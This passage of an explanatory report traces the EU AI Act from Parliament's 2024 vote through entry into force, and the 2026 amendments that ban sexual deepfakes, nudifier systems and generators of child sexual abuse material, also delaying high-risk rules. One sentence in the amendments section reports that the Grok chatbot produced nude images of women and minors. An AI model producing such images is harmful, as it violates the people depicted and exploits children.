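After the ambassadors approved the text in February, Parliament's two lead committees endorsed it on 13 February, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. The full Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Radel-Cormann, 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The text received 24 more votes than in June 2023, even though it no longer contained the full ban. The return of the exceptions may have won over some EPP members, but the totals don't show who changed sides.

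According to Agence Europe, many members praised their negotiators' victories in the debate the day before. Sergey Lagodinsky, the negotiator for Greens/EFA, one of the groups that had fought for the ban, was more candid (Greens/EFA, 2024). The text supports both his statement that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust" and his view that Parliament had substantially improved on the Commission's proposal.

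According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the Council approved the Act on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The prohibitions in Article 5 did not apply until 2 February 2025, and the Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

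### The 2026 amendments

The EU has since added sexual deepfakes to the list of banned practices. Spain proposed the ban in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced nude images of women and minors. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) is the Spanish government's own account and credits Spain, though it also mentions French support. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* independently links the ban to the Grok scandal.

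Negotiators agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved them on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. From 2 December 2026, the amended Article 5 also prohibits "nudifier" systems, which create intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The same amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Austrian business chamber's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (WKO, 2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules would have started, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay should also affect after-the-fact identification by the police. Parliament had wanted to ban most of it in 2023, but the final Act classed it as high-risk, so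 the duties for that class now start in December 2027.
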